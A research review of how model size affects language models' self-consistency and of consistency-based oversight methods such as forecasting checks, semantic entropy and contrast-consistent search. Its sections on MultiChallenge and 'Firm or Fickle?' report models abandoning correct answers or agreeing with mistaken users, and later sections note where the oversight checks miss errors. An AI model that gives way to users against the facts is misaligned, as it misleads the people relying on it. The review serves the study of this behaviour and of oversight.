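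On larger tests, relative consistency can be higher for the model with fewer correct answers and fewer fully correct pairs. Johnson and Marasović describe two models tested on 100 pairs. The first gets 130 of 200 answers right, with both answers right in 45 pairs, while the second gets 150 answers and 55 pairs right. Random errors would give about 42 fully correct pairs at the first model's accuracy and 56 at the second's, so the first model's relative consistency is 93.0% and the second's is 37.1%. A larger model could likewise make fewer contradictions only because it makes fewer mistakes.

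They also applied the measure to two sizes of UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model, on a test of how well models understand negation in a text. On one set of pairs, the smaller version got 66.84% of the answers and 42.86% of the pairs right, for a relative consistency of 17%. The larger version, with three billion parameters, got 74.23% of the answers and 56.12% of the pairs right, for a relative consistency of 81%.

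The jump from 17% to 81% comes from a few pairs. The percentages imply a test of 196 pairs, of which the smaller model got 84 fully right and the larger one 110. Random errors would have given about 87 and 108. The smaller model was therefore about three pairs below chance and the larger one about two above, which is weak evidence that size improves consistency beyond accuracy.

Relative consistency also assumes that all questions are equally difficult, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge. If some pairs are easy and others hard, right answers cluster in the easy pairs, and a model gets a high score without connecting the two questions. The GSM8K calculation above has the same limitation, but it compared models on nearly the same questions, so differences in difficulty should affect them all similarly.

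### Consistent wrong answers

Another way to separate coherence from accuracy is to look only at questions the model gets wrong. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 in *From Form(s) to Meaning*. They had the model paraphrase English questions or translate them into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, then answer both versions, and they checked whether the answers meant the same thing. If the model names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and Marrakesch in German, it is wrong both times but consistent.

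A model can learn a correct answer separately from English and German text, so its correct answers in the two languages may agree without coming from a shared representation. Ohmer and colleagues argue that this is much less likely for wrong answers, because the same error would have to appear in the training data for both languages. Matching wrong answers are therefore stronger evidence that the model uses one representation of the fact for both languages. The argument works best for open questions, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match.

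GPT-3.5 was always more consistent on questions it got right in English than on those it got wrong. Its answers also varied when it received the same English question twice, because the temperature was 0.2, but this variation explained only part of the difference. Ohmer and colleagues conclude that the model had worked out many of its matching right answers separately for each version of a question.

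Differences in accuracy also limit a model's consistency. If it gets 80% of the questions right in one language and 60% in another, at least 20% of its answers must differ, so its consistency can't exceed 80%. GPT-3.5 stayed well below the limit even on simple facts. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, its consistency was 61.5% when the question was paraphrased, compared with 88.9% when it answered the original English question twice. It often named the winner of a different medal in the same race, or a medallist from another competition.

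Ohmer and colleagues tested a single model, so their study cannot show whether consistency improves with scale. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often wrong answers match in several sizes of the same model. Grading answers only as correct or incorrect is not enough, because it puts all wrong answers in one category.

### Choices between outcomes

Accuracy can't produce agreement on questions with no right answer, such as questions about preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes in independent queries. They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a score so that the model tends to choose the higher-scoring outcome. They report that the choices of more capable models fit such a function better and are more often transitive, meaning that a model that chooses A over B and B over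 C also chooses A over C. They measured capability by scores on a general knowledge benchmark, so this too is a trend with capability and only indirectly with the number of parameters.

A model that chooses at random will often violate transitivity. When it compares each pair of three options, two of the eight possible sets of choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so it will produce a cycle 25% of the time. But any rule that scores each option separately and picks the higher score is transitive. A model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would never produce a cycle, but researchers could not infer its values from those choices. Transitive choices across separate queries are evidence of a stable basis for choosing, and researchers need other tests to identify that basis.

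Forcing a choice is also a problem, because a tester who accepts only "A" or "B" gets an answer even if the model has no preference, and the model may then choose by position. If it always picks the option listed first, and the tester asks each question in both orders and averages the results, the model seems indifferent between the two outcomes even though its two answers contradict each other every time. A utility function fitted to the averages can therefore look orderly while the separate answers disagree.

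When a model chooses between described outcomes, it is also stating what it would prefer. Kocielnik and colleagues found with sycophancy that a model's stated intentions may not predict what it does in a separate query.

### Variation between repeated runs

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines how much a model's errors vary when it attempts the same task repeatedly. In the terms used earlier, this is mostly variation between samples of one prompt, not contradiction between related questions. The paper, which came out of Anthropic's Fellows programme, splits errors into two parts:

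error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to switch between options. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. The paper links high error-incoherence to failures that resemble industrial accidents, and low error-incoherence to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The paper is named after an earlier theory that entities become less coherent as they get more intelligent.

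According to the abstract, the effect of scale depends on the experiment, but larger, more capable models were more incoherent in several settings. The clearest case is an artificial task in which the researchers trained models to imitate an optimiser, a program that improves a solution step by step. Larger models reduced bias more than variance on this task, so variance made up a larger share of their error.

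*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is a selective account of the results. According to the critique, incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. Gemma 3, tested at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest. The critique dismisses some other rising trends, including those for Qwen3, as noise. It also argues that the small models in the optimiser task were biased because they couldn't follow the procedure, so their bias isn't evidence about wrong goals. The critic accepts the paper's finding that incoherence rises as tasks get longer.

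The definition makes the trend with scale hard to interpret even where the measurements are sound. Suppose a small model estimates a number with a bias of 4 and a variance of 4, so its error is 16 + 4 = 20 and its incoherence is 4/20, or 20%. A larger model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 3, so its error is 1 + 3 = 4 and its incoherence is 3/4, or 75%. The larger model's answers vary less from run to run and are closer to the truth, but its incoherence is almost four times as high. Error-incoherence can therefore rise while agreement between runs improves. The critique similarly points out that a broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent.

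The paper's researchers accepted some of these points in a reply posted on their behalf under the critique, and said they are working on a revision. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured. They distinguished this from correlation between errors within a single transcript, which the paper did not study.

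## Does consistency inside one conversation improve in the same way?

The evidence on how model size affects consistency is weaker within one conversation than across separate queries. Most within-conversation tests check whether a model keeps to an earlier statement when a user disputes it, and few compare different sizes of the same model.

### Conversations that models tend to fail

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 test conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a user message that the model must answer. One of its four categories is self-coherence, which has 50 conversations. In one example, the assistant's instructions for setting up an e-reader include registering the device after connecting it to wifi. The user later says that the wifi works, so all that's left is to choose a book. A model passes if it keeps to the earlier instructions,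 but most of the leading models agreed with the user here.

To write the conversations, the researchers had one language model play the user and one of six leading models, picked at random, play the assistant. Human annotators then edited the conversations. The model being tested therefore usually sees statements attributed to it that it never made, as in CAPE's falsified history.

The annotators kept a conversation only if at least three of the six leading models failed it. The average score of those six could therefore hardly exceed 50%, however coherent they were. The scores help rank models, but they don't show how often a model contradicts itself in ordinary use.

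| Model | Self-coherence | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| o1-preview | 34.1% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.0% | 14.9% |
| Mistral Large | 20.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.6% | 20.0% |

The researchers also tested open models, including three pairs of different sizes.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
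| Llama 3.2 and 3.3 | 6% (3 billion parameters) | 20% (70 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% (14 billion) | 16% (72 billion) |
| Mixtral | 12% (8x7B) | 8% (8x22B) |

With 50 conversations, these gaps amount to seven, two and two conversations. Only the Llama gap is large enough to suggest an effect of size, but those two models come from different releases. Changing the prompt can matter more than size. In *GraphIF* (2025), an added prompting method raised the self-coherence score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 10% to 20%, above the 72-billion-parameter model's score in the table. Very low scores are also hard to interpret. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports self-coherence scores of 2% to 9% for its Gemma 2 and Llama 2 models, and warns that low scores on the benchmark limit the conclusions.

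### The newest scores

Overall scores on MultiChallenge have risen a great deal. In October 2026, Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, listed GPT 6.1 Sol first with 81.95% and Gemini 4 Argon second with 78.70%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the original paper because Scale Labs changed the judging model and revised 54 tasks in February 2026, according to its leaderboard page.

The leaderboard gives one score for all four categories. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, looked at the categories separately and found that models had improved most at remembering information about the user and following earlier instructions, while self-coherence remained "stubbornly difficult". They don't list self-coherence scores by model, but they report that each of the ten best models scored above about 38.5%. Of the six models in the first table, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored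 that high, so the leading models have probably improved. The size of the gain is uncertain because the judge and tasks changed.

The newest self-coherence scores for individual leading models come from spoken conversations. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) had people talk to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model made a mistake, then gave the same conversation to other models. They excluded contrived attempts to trip the model up and counted only unjustified contradictions.

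| Model | Self-coherence | All categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 54.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with reasoning | 41.0% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 41.0% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.3% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 31.3% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 26.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini Audio Preview | 20.5% | 14.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, but self-coherence was its weakest category. Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model, came within five points of GPT-4o Audio Preview on self-coherence. That gap is well within the margin of error, about ten points either way for a score near 30%. The paper lists 117 self-coherence conversations, but the scores are consistent with 83, the number given in *From Awareness to Adherence* (2026). Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 23 points, far more than any difference in the table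 that might be due to model size.

Self-coherence also fell as the user's recordings got longer, from 33.3% on shorter tasks to 20.0% on tasks with three to five minutes of audio. In the text version, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no visible trend in overall scores as the number of turns increased, but their conversations averaged only about 1,200 words.

### Giving way to a user

A model can contradict itself unprompted or drop a statement because a user objects. MultiChallenge combines the two in one score. Some of its cases require a model that has given a figure, such as 700 places at a school, not to give a different one later. The e-reader example tests whether the model gives in to a mistaken user.

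Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, tested only the second behaviour. They asked six models multiple-choice questions on 44 subjects, then challenged each correct first answer for eight rounds. The eight kinds of challenge included "Are you sure?", a rude reply, a claim to be an expert, a claim that most people disagree, and a wrong answer offered as the user's own view. In one experiment they repeated the same challenge in every round, and in the other they used all eight in random order.

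| Model | Later answers correct | Average round of first change | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 6.84 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.1% | 4.38 | 1.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 60.9% | 6.02 | 1.64 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 5.28 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.8% | 3.88 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.6% | 4.59 | 1.45 |

(The paper's text gives earlier rounds than its table for Gemini and Llama, 2.65 and 3.86.)

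The weighted score gives more weight to earlier correct answers. A correct answer at position i adds γⁱ to the score, where γ is below one half, and a wrong answer adds nothing. One correct answer therefore counts for more than all later answers combined. With γ = 0.4, a model that is right only at positions 0 and 1 scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. A model that is wrong only at position 1 scores about 1.27 over nine positions, even though it gives six more correct answers.

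Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first answers were the most accurate, with 85% correct compared with 78% for GPT-4o, but it abandoned them sooner and more often when challenged. Initial accuracy therefore doesn't predict how firmly a model holds its position. Claude and Qwen lost more accuracy when the challenges varied than when the same one was repeated, while Llama was especially sensitive to users who claimed expertise. The study includes only one model from each family, so it can't show whether model size has an effect.

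Instructions and other text in the context also affected firmness. GPT-4o averaged about 71% correct by default and 64% when the system message described a friendly user. When the researchers added the model's own confidence in each answer to the conversation history, its average rose to 74.8%.

A model's answers can be much less stable when a follow-up opposes them than when it is neutral. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o almost never changed an answer it could see when the advice was blank, but usually did when the advice opposed it. It would therefore seem almost perfectly coherent within a context if tested with neutral follow-ups, but very unstable if tested with objections. GPT-4o was the firmest of the six models in Li and colleagues' study. The results may differ because Kumaran and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which it was unsure.

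A model whose first answer was wrong should accept a correct objection, so changing its answer isn't always a fault. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from correct answers. MultiChallenge checks whether the final reply meets a requirement that annotators wrote for that conversation.

### When one false claim follows another

Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint from July 2026 by a researcher at the company Obviously Wrong, is about long answers given without interruption from the user, in which one false claim tends to follow another. The abstract begins, "Bigger language models are less reliable."

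The models were open ones from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, with reasoning switched off. Claude, with access to web search, divided each answer into claims and marked each as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then calculated the relative risk, which is the rate of false claims after a false claim divided by the rate after a true one. The comparison covers four Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, not the full range up to 32 billion, and the figures below come only from answers that contained both true and false claims.

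| Qwen3 size | Next claim false after a true claim | Next claim false after a false claim | Relative risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The larger models made false claims less often, both after true claims and after false ones. The relative risk rose because the rate fell faster after true claims. That rate also limits how high the relative risk can go. If 74% of claims after a true claim are false, the relative risk can't exceed 1/0.74, or 1.35, while at 29% the limit is 3.45. The smallest model therefore couldn't have matched the largest one's relative risk.

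Two measures without this problem change mostly between the two smallest models. The difference between the rates is 6 points for the smallest model, 20 for the next, and 21 for the two largest. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a false claim after a false claim with those after a true claim, is about 1.4 for the smallest model and between 2.3 and 2.4 for the other three. One false claim makes another more likely in all four models, but the link hardly grows from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

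Chakrabarti also tried to show that the sampling process causes some of these errors. Chakrabarti found places in an answer where the smaller model gave too little probability to a larger model's preferred token, and changed the smaller model's probabilities there so that its disagreement with the larger model varied less from token to token but stayed the same on average. The rate of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 13 to 33 points in six models. Making the disagreement vary more didn't help the Qwen3 and OLMo models. This suggests that some false claims come from unlucky draws that the model then builds on. However, Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and four of the six models had only 20 to 23 answers each.

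A second version of the experiment applied the change only between two consecutive false claims, and 21–60% of the second claims were no longer false. This is weaker evidence because Chakrabarti had selected cases in which the second claim was false, so sampling the text again without the change would also have made some of those claims true.

### What low semantic entropy means here

Chakrabarti also scored each false claim by semantic entropy, which detects errors by measuring disagreement between samples. To compute the score, Chakrabarti sorted 25 separate answers to the original prompt by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The score is 0 if all 25 fall into the same group and about 1.10 if they are spread evenly over the three.

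| Qwen3 size | First false claim in a run | False claims directly after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 |

Chakrabarti takes the lower scores of later claims as a sign of renewed confidence after the first mistake. But the 25 answers are new ones that don't contain that mistake, and most may not mention the later claim. If 24 answers don't mention a claim and one contradicts it, the score is 0.168, almost exactly the average for later claims in the 8-billion-parameter model. A low score can therefore mean that the other answers support the claim or that they don't mention it, and the averages don't distinguish the two.

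### Does reliability fall with size?

The headline about larger models rests mainly on a measure that Chakrabarti calls degradation. It is the relative rise in the error rate from the start of an answer to the end:

degradation = (error rate at end − error rate at start) / error rate at start

The error rate at the end is therefore the starting error rate multiplied by (1 + degradation). On LongFact++, a set of open-ended questions, degradation rises from 13.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 152.8% for the largest. But the starting error rate falls from 63.0% to 11.1%, so the error rate at the end still falls, from 71.8% (63.0 × 1.139) to 28.1% (11.1 × 2.528). The next table gives the same calculation for all six sizes and for the two other benchmarks, FActScore (biographies) and WildHallucinations (subjects that came up in real conversations with chatbots).

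| Qwen3 size | LongFact++, start | LongFact++, end | FActScore, start | FActScore, end | WildHallucinations, start | WildHallucinations, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 71.8% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 56.9% | 90.1% | 95.3% | 65.6% | 87.9% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49.4% | 66.5% | 92.2% | 58.8% | 82.3% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 41.7% | 42.4% | 69.2% | 49.8% | 87.1% |
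| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.8% | 35.9% | 53.6% | 70.4% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28.1% | 13.8% | 45.5% | 45.0% | 85.4% |

On LongFact++, each larger model made fewer errors than the last, both at the start and at the end of its answers. Across whole answers, the average share of unsupported claims fell from 62.9% to 24.8%. Bigger models are therefore more reliable on this benchmark, if "reliable" means making fewer false claims.

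The abstract also reports that degradation grows by up to 39 times. This is the increase on FActScore from 5.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 229.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model started with an error rate of 90.1%, so its degradation could not have exceeded 11% even if every claim at the end of its answers had been false.

A narrower version of the claim holds up. On LongFact++, the odds of a false claim were about 1.5 times higher at the end of an answer than at the start for the smallest model, and about 3.1 times higher for the largest. Odds aren't subject to the same ceiling, and the ratio was also larger for the largest model than for the smallest in the Llama and OLMo families. Larger models therefore lose more of their initial advantage as an answer goes on. On WildHallucinations, the largest Qwen3 model led the smallest by 44 points at the start and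 by only about 6 at the end.

The pattern is less regular on FActScore. The 32-billion-parameter model had a higher error rate at the end than the 14-billion one, but the test used only 64 biographies and the uncertainty is wide. In the OLMo family, the larger model's errors rose less steeply, and the rise was not statistically significant.

A rising error rate also doesn't prove that earlier mistakes cause later ones. A model may mention the best-known facts first and then move on to obscure ones, which would raise the error rate even if each claim were independent of the others. Chakrabarti's statistical model accounts for some answers being harder than others, but not for claims getting harder within an answer. All the labels depend on Claude's judgement, which no human has checked.

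### Comparing the two trends

Chakrabarti's results don't show that within-context coherence declines with size. The labels record whether a claim is false, and a false claim can agree perfectly with the false claim before it, as GPT-4's invented factorisations did in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. We would expect a stronger link between consecutive errors if larger models fitted their later statements more closely to their earlier ones, but it could also arise if difficult topics cluster together in an answer.

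The paraphrase test of Faghih and colleagues was also run on Qwen3 models of the same sizes. As model size increased from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, rewording a GSM8K question changed the grade less and less often, while Chakrabarti's relative risk rose. The two results are compatible because the paraphrase test measures how often a question's wording changes the grade, while relative risk measures how errors group together within an answer.

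CAPE and the questionnaire study by Tosato and colleagues gave the same models both kinds of test at several sizes. In both, conversation history improved stability more in larger models than in the smallest ones, though in CAPE the middle-sized Llama model gained most. Both studies compare answers between runs, so they don't show whether the statements within one conversation are consistent with each other.

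Chakrabarti's data come closest to such a comparison on factual claims. As models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, consecutive errors became more closely linked, and separate answers disagreed less about false claims, as measured by semantic entropy. But the entropy scores cover only false claims, and many of the separate answers may not have mentioned those claims.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that larger models are more consistent across contexts, with much of the improvement due to accuracy. It doesn't establish how quickly consistency within a context improves with size, so the two rates can't be compared. MultiChallenge selects conversations that models fail, which lowers scores. Simple follow-up questions can raise scores, because self-conditioning alone can make the answers agree, which leaves little room for larger models to do better.

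A direct comparison would need to test several sizes of one model family on the same pairs of related questions in three conditions: separate queries, one conversation with neutral follow-ups, and one conversation in which the user objects. It would also need to report accuracy in each condition, to correct for accuracy's effect on agreement.

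## Which kind of coherence do consistency-based oversight methods depend on?

Most consistency-based oversight methods depend on across-context coherence, because they ask a model related questions in separate queries. Internal coherence maximization and cross-examination in debate also show the model some of its earlier output, so they depend partly on within-context coherence. All of these methods miss some kinds of incoherence.

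### Contradictions as evidence of error

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) addresses models whose decisions are too good for people to grade. People can still know how the right answers must relate to one another. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which.

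The researchers first tried this on chess, where programs already play better than people. They looked for pairs of positions that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, should have rated the same but did not. The engine rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
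|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The chess engine Leela rates each board separately, much like a language model answering each question in a fresh context. Serious failures were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then lowered its estimate to 0% after Black played the move it had recommended. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did, though fewer small ones. A low failure rate on random positions therefore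 doesn't rule out weaknesses that a deliberate search would find.

Next they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events, with each question in a separate query. They repeated each query and took the median answer to reduce random variation. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
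|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Quantities such as sports records move in one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The Bayes' rule figures aren't directly comparable with the others because the researchers took the square root of the mismatch before applying the threshold. A Bayes' rule mismatch just above 0.04 therefore counts as strong, while the mismatch for an event and its opposite must exceed 0.2.

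The last column comes from an attempt to make GPT-4 more consistent. Researchers prompted it to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. The model then reasoned about the same pair in one context whichever question it was asked, so it could make the two probabilities sum to 1. Strong violations fell from 19 to 5 of 175 negation pairs, but rose from 13 to 18 of 104 paraphrase sets and from 30 to 35 of 51 Bayes' rule cases. The researchers treat these increases as slight and not significant. Within-context coherence thus improved across-context coherence on the relation the prompt named, but not on the others.

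In the third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, and the researchers altered each criminal record in ten ways. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but changed that decision when the record was worse. The researchers suggest that the rate is low because each case has so few features that the model can apply a simple rule. A simple rule can be consistent and still produce bad legal decisions, which this check would not detect.

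Fluri and colleagues warn that passing consistency checks doesn't make a model trustworthy. Their tests also don't measure within-context coherence, because no query includes the model's answer to another query. A model could pass them all and still abandon a correct answer as soon as a user objects.

### Betting against a forecaster

Fluri and colleagues scored each kind of check on its own scale, which makes the scores hard to compare. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common unit based on arbitrage, which is trading on mismatched prices for a guaranteed profit. The paper treats the model's forecasts as prices in a betting market. The larger the profit a trader could guarantee at those prices, the more inconsistent the forecasts are.

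Suppose a model gives one wording of a question a probability of 0.7 and another wording 0.4. In this market, a trader who moves a price from old to new earns ln(new/old) if the event happens and ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)) if it doesn't. The trader moves both prices to 0.555:

- if the event happens: ln(0.555/0.7) + ln(0.555/0.4) = −0.232 + 0.327 = 0.095
- if it doesn't: ln(0.445/0.3) + ln(0.445/0.6) = 0.394 − 0.299 = 0.095

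The trader earns 0.095 either way, so the violation is 0.095. Two wordings with the same probability would leave no guaranteed profit.

Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite give a violation of about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their violation is about 0.057 because the measure penalizes errors near certainty more heavily.

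There are ten checks, and the forecaster answers each question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the stronger reasoning models of 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction markets and 52% on questions written from news articles. On checks where one event implies another, it failed 27% and 18%, respectively.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Across forecasters, the correlation between this score and the average arbitrage violation was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlation varied widely between checks. It was 0.92 and 0.71 for the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), but 0.60 and −0.36 for negation. The overall correlation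 arises partly because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

A forecaster can also pass some checks without knowing anything. As Paleka and colleagues point out, one that always answers 50% passes the paraphrase and negation checks. It fails the conditional check, with a violation of about 0.069, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be one reason the conditional check was more informative.

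They also tried to repair inconsistent forecasts with a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its forecasts with the prices a trader would set. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but not reliably on other checks, and they weren't reliably more accurate. Training for accuracy may improve consistency more broadly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a later study in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced arbitrage violations, although the training didn't target consistency.

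### Checking many forecasts at once

A contradiction may appear only when a tester considers several forecasts together. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked about a stock's movement the next day, measured in standard deviations. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a movement between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. No two of these numbers conflict, but the first two should add up to the third, and their sum is only 0.7833. A trader who buys a third of a unit of each narrow bet and sells a third of a unit of the broad one makes about 0.011 whatever happens.

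Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest guaranteed profit over all 14 such events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. They asked every question in an independent session to imitate users who ask related questions without shared context. Across 15 models, the average profit varied roughly a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

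The result also depended on the prompt. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, adding a news headline or instructions on how to forecast increased the guaranteed profit considerably, while adding a table of past frequencies reduced it. Irrelevant details could increase the profit tenfold. A model that passes with one prompt format may therefore fail with another on the same events.

Developers can also remove contradictions after the model has answered. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.1 forecaster answer each question separately. They then gave a smaller model a group of related questions, along with the forecasts and the reasoning behind them. They had trained this model to improve accuracy and reduce contradictions while staying close to the original forecasts. Violations fell by 82–90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, compared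 with only 2.7% without the forecaster's reasoning in the prompt.

A comparison method that used a language model without this training removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. An overseer who saw only the reconciled forecasts would have rated the less accurate system as more consistent, so reconciled forecasts are a poor test of the system that produced them. The overseer needs the original forecasts to learn about across-context coherence.

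### Comparing several samples

Some error detectors ask a model the same question many times. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, takes a model's answer and samples more answers to the same prompt. In one version, a language model judges, sentence by sentence, whether each extra answer supports the original. If 5 of 20 extra answers don't support a sentence, its score is 0.25. A high score suggests that the model made the sentence up.

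Semantic entropy groups whole answers that mean the same thing and adds up −s × ln(s) over the groups, where s is each group's share of the samples. If seven of ten samples say the museum in the earlier example opened in 1962 and three say 1964, the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61.

Each sample comes from a separate query, so the method compares answers across contexts, but it detects only variation between samples from the same prompt. A model that always says yes to both Lisbon questions has a semantic entropy of 0 on each. An error that the model repeats in every sample also scores 0, and Chakrabarti found that false claims that follow another false claim tend to score low.

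Training on agreement between samples has the same limit. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) notes that "self-consistency" methods reward agreement among samples, not coherent probabilities for related statements. Such training could make the model answer yes to both Lisbon questions more reliably.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt, 2022) describes contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for coherence in a model's internal activations instead of its answers. The method turns each yes/no question into a pair of texts, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and runs the model on each text separately. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to estimate the probability that the text is true.

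The training uses no correct answers. For a statement s and its negation, it minimises

[p(s) − (1 − p(not s))]² + min(p(s), p(not s))²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities sum to one. The second penalises uncertain outputs, since a probe that always outputs 0.5 would otherwise have a loss of 0. If the probe gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

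The method depends on across-context coherence, because the model processes the two texts separately and the probe must treat them as opposites. A high loss on a pair means that the probe has failed to do so. It doesn't show that the model would contradict itself if asked the question, because the method doesn't use the model's answers.

Probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of 0, and so do 0 and 1, so the loss doesn't determine which side is true, and a person has to decide which way round to read the probe. The loss also doesn't measure truth. If each prompt states the user's opinion, "The user agrees with this text" is true of exactly one text in each pair, so a probe that tracks the user's opinion can also reach a loss of 0. Burns and colleagues found that the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the model's own answers across six models and ten sets of questions, so it often did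 find something close to truth in those tests, but they needed the correct answers to establish this. A probe may also stop working during a conversation, because the direction that separated true from false answers in Gemma could reverse on the topics under discussion.

### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization is a way of labelling data without human labels. Wen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The model labels a set of claims as true or false, and an algorithm keeps changing the labels to raise the following score:

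score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

For each claim, the algorithm gives the model all the other claims with their labels and measures the probability the model assigns to that claim's label. The weight α sets how much these predictions count relative to contradictions, which the algorithm finds with simple logical rules.

An invented example shows why the score needs both parts. A set of four claims includes "Lisbon is further north than New York" and "New York is further north than Lisbon". If every claim is labelled "true", the pattern is easy to continue, and the model might predict each label with a probability of 0.95. The log probabilities then sum to 4 × ln 0.95, or −0.21. With the correct labels, the model might predict each one with a probability of 0.8, for a sum of 4 × ln 0.8, or −0.89. The wrong labelling would therefore score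 higher on predictability alone. But it contains a contradiction, which lowers its score to −1.21 when α = 1, below the correct labelling's −0.89.

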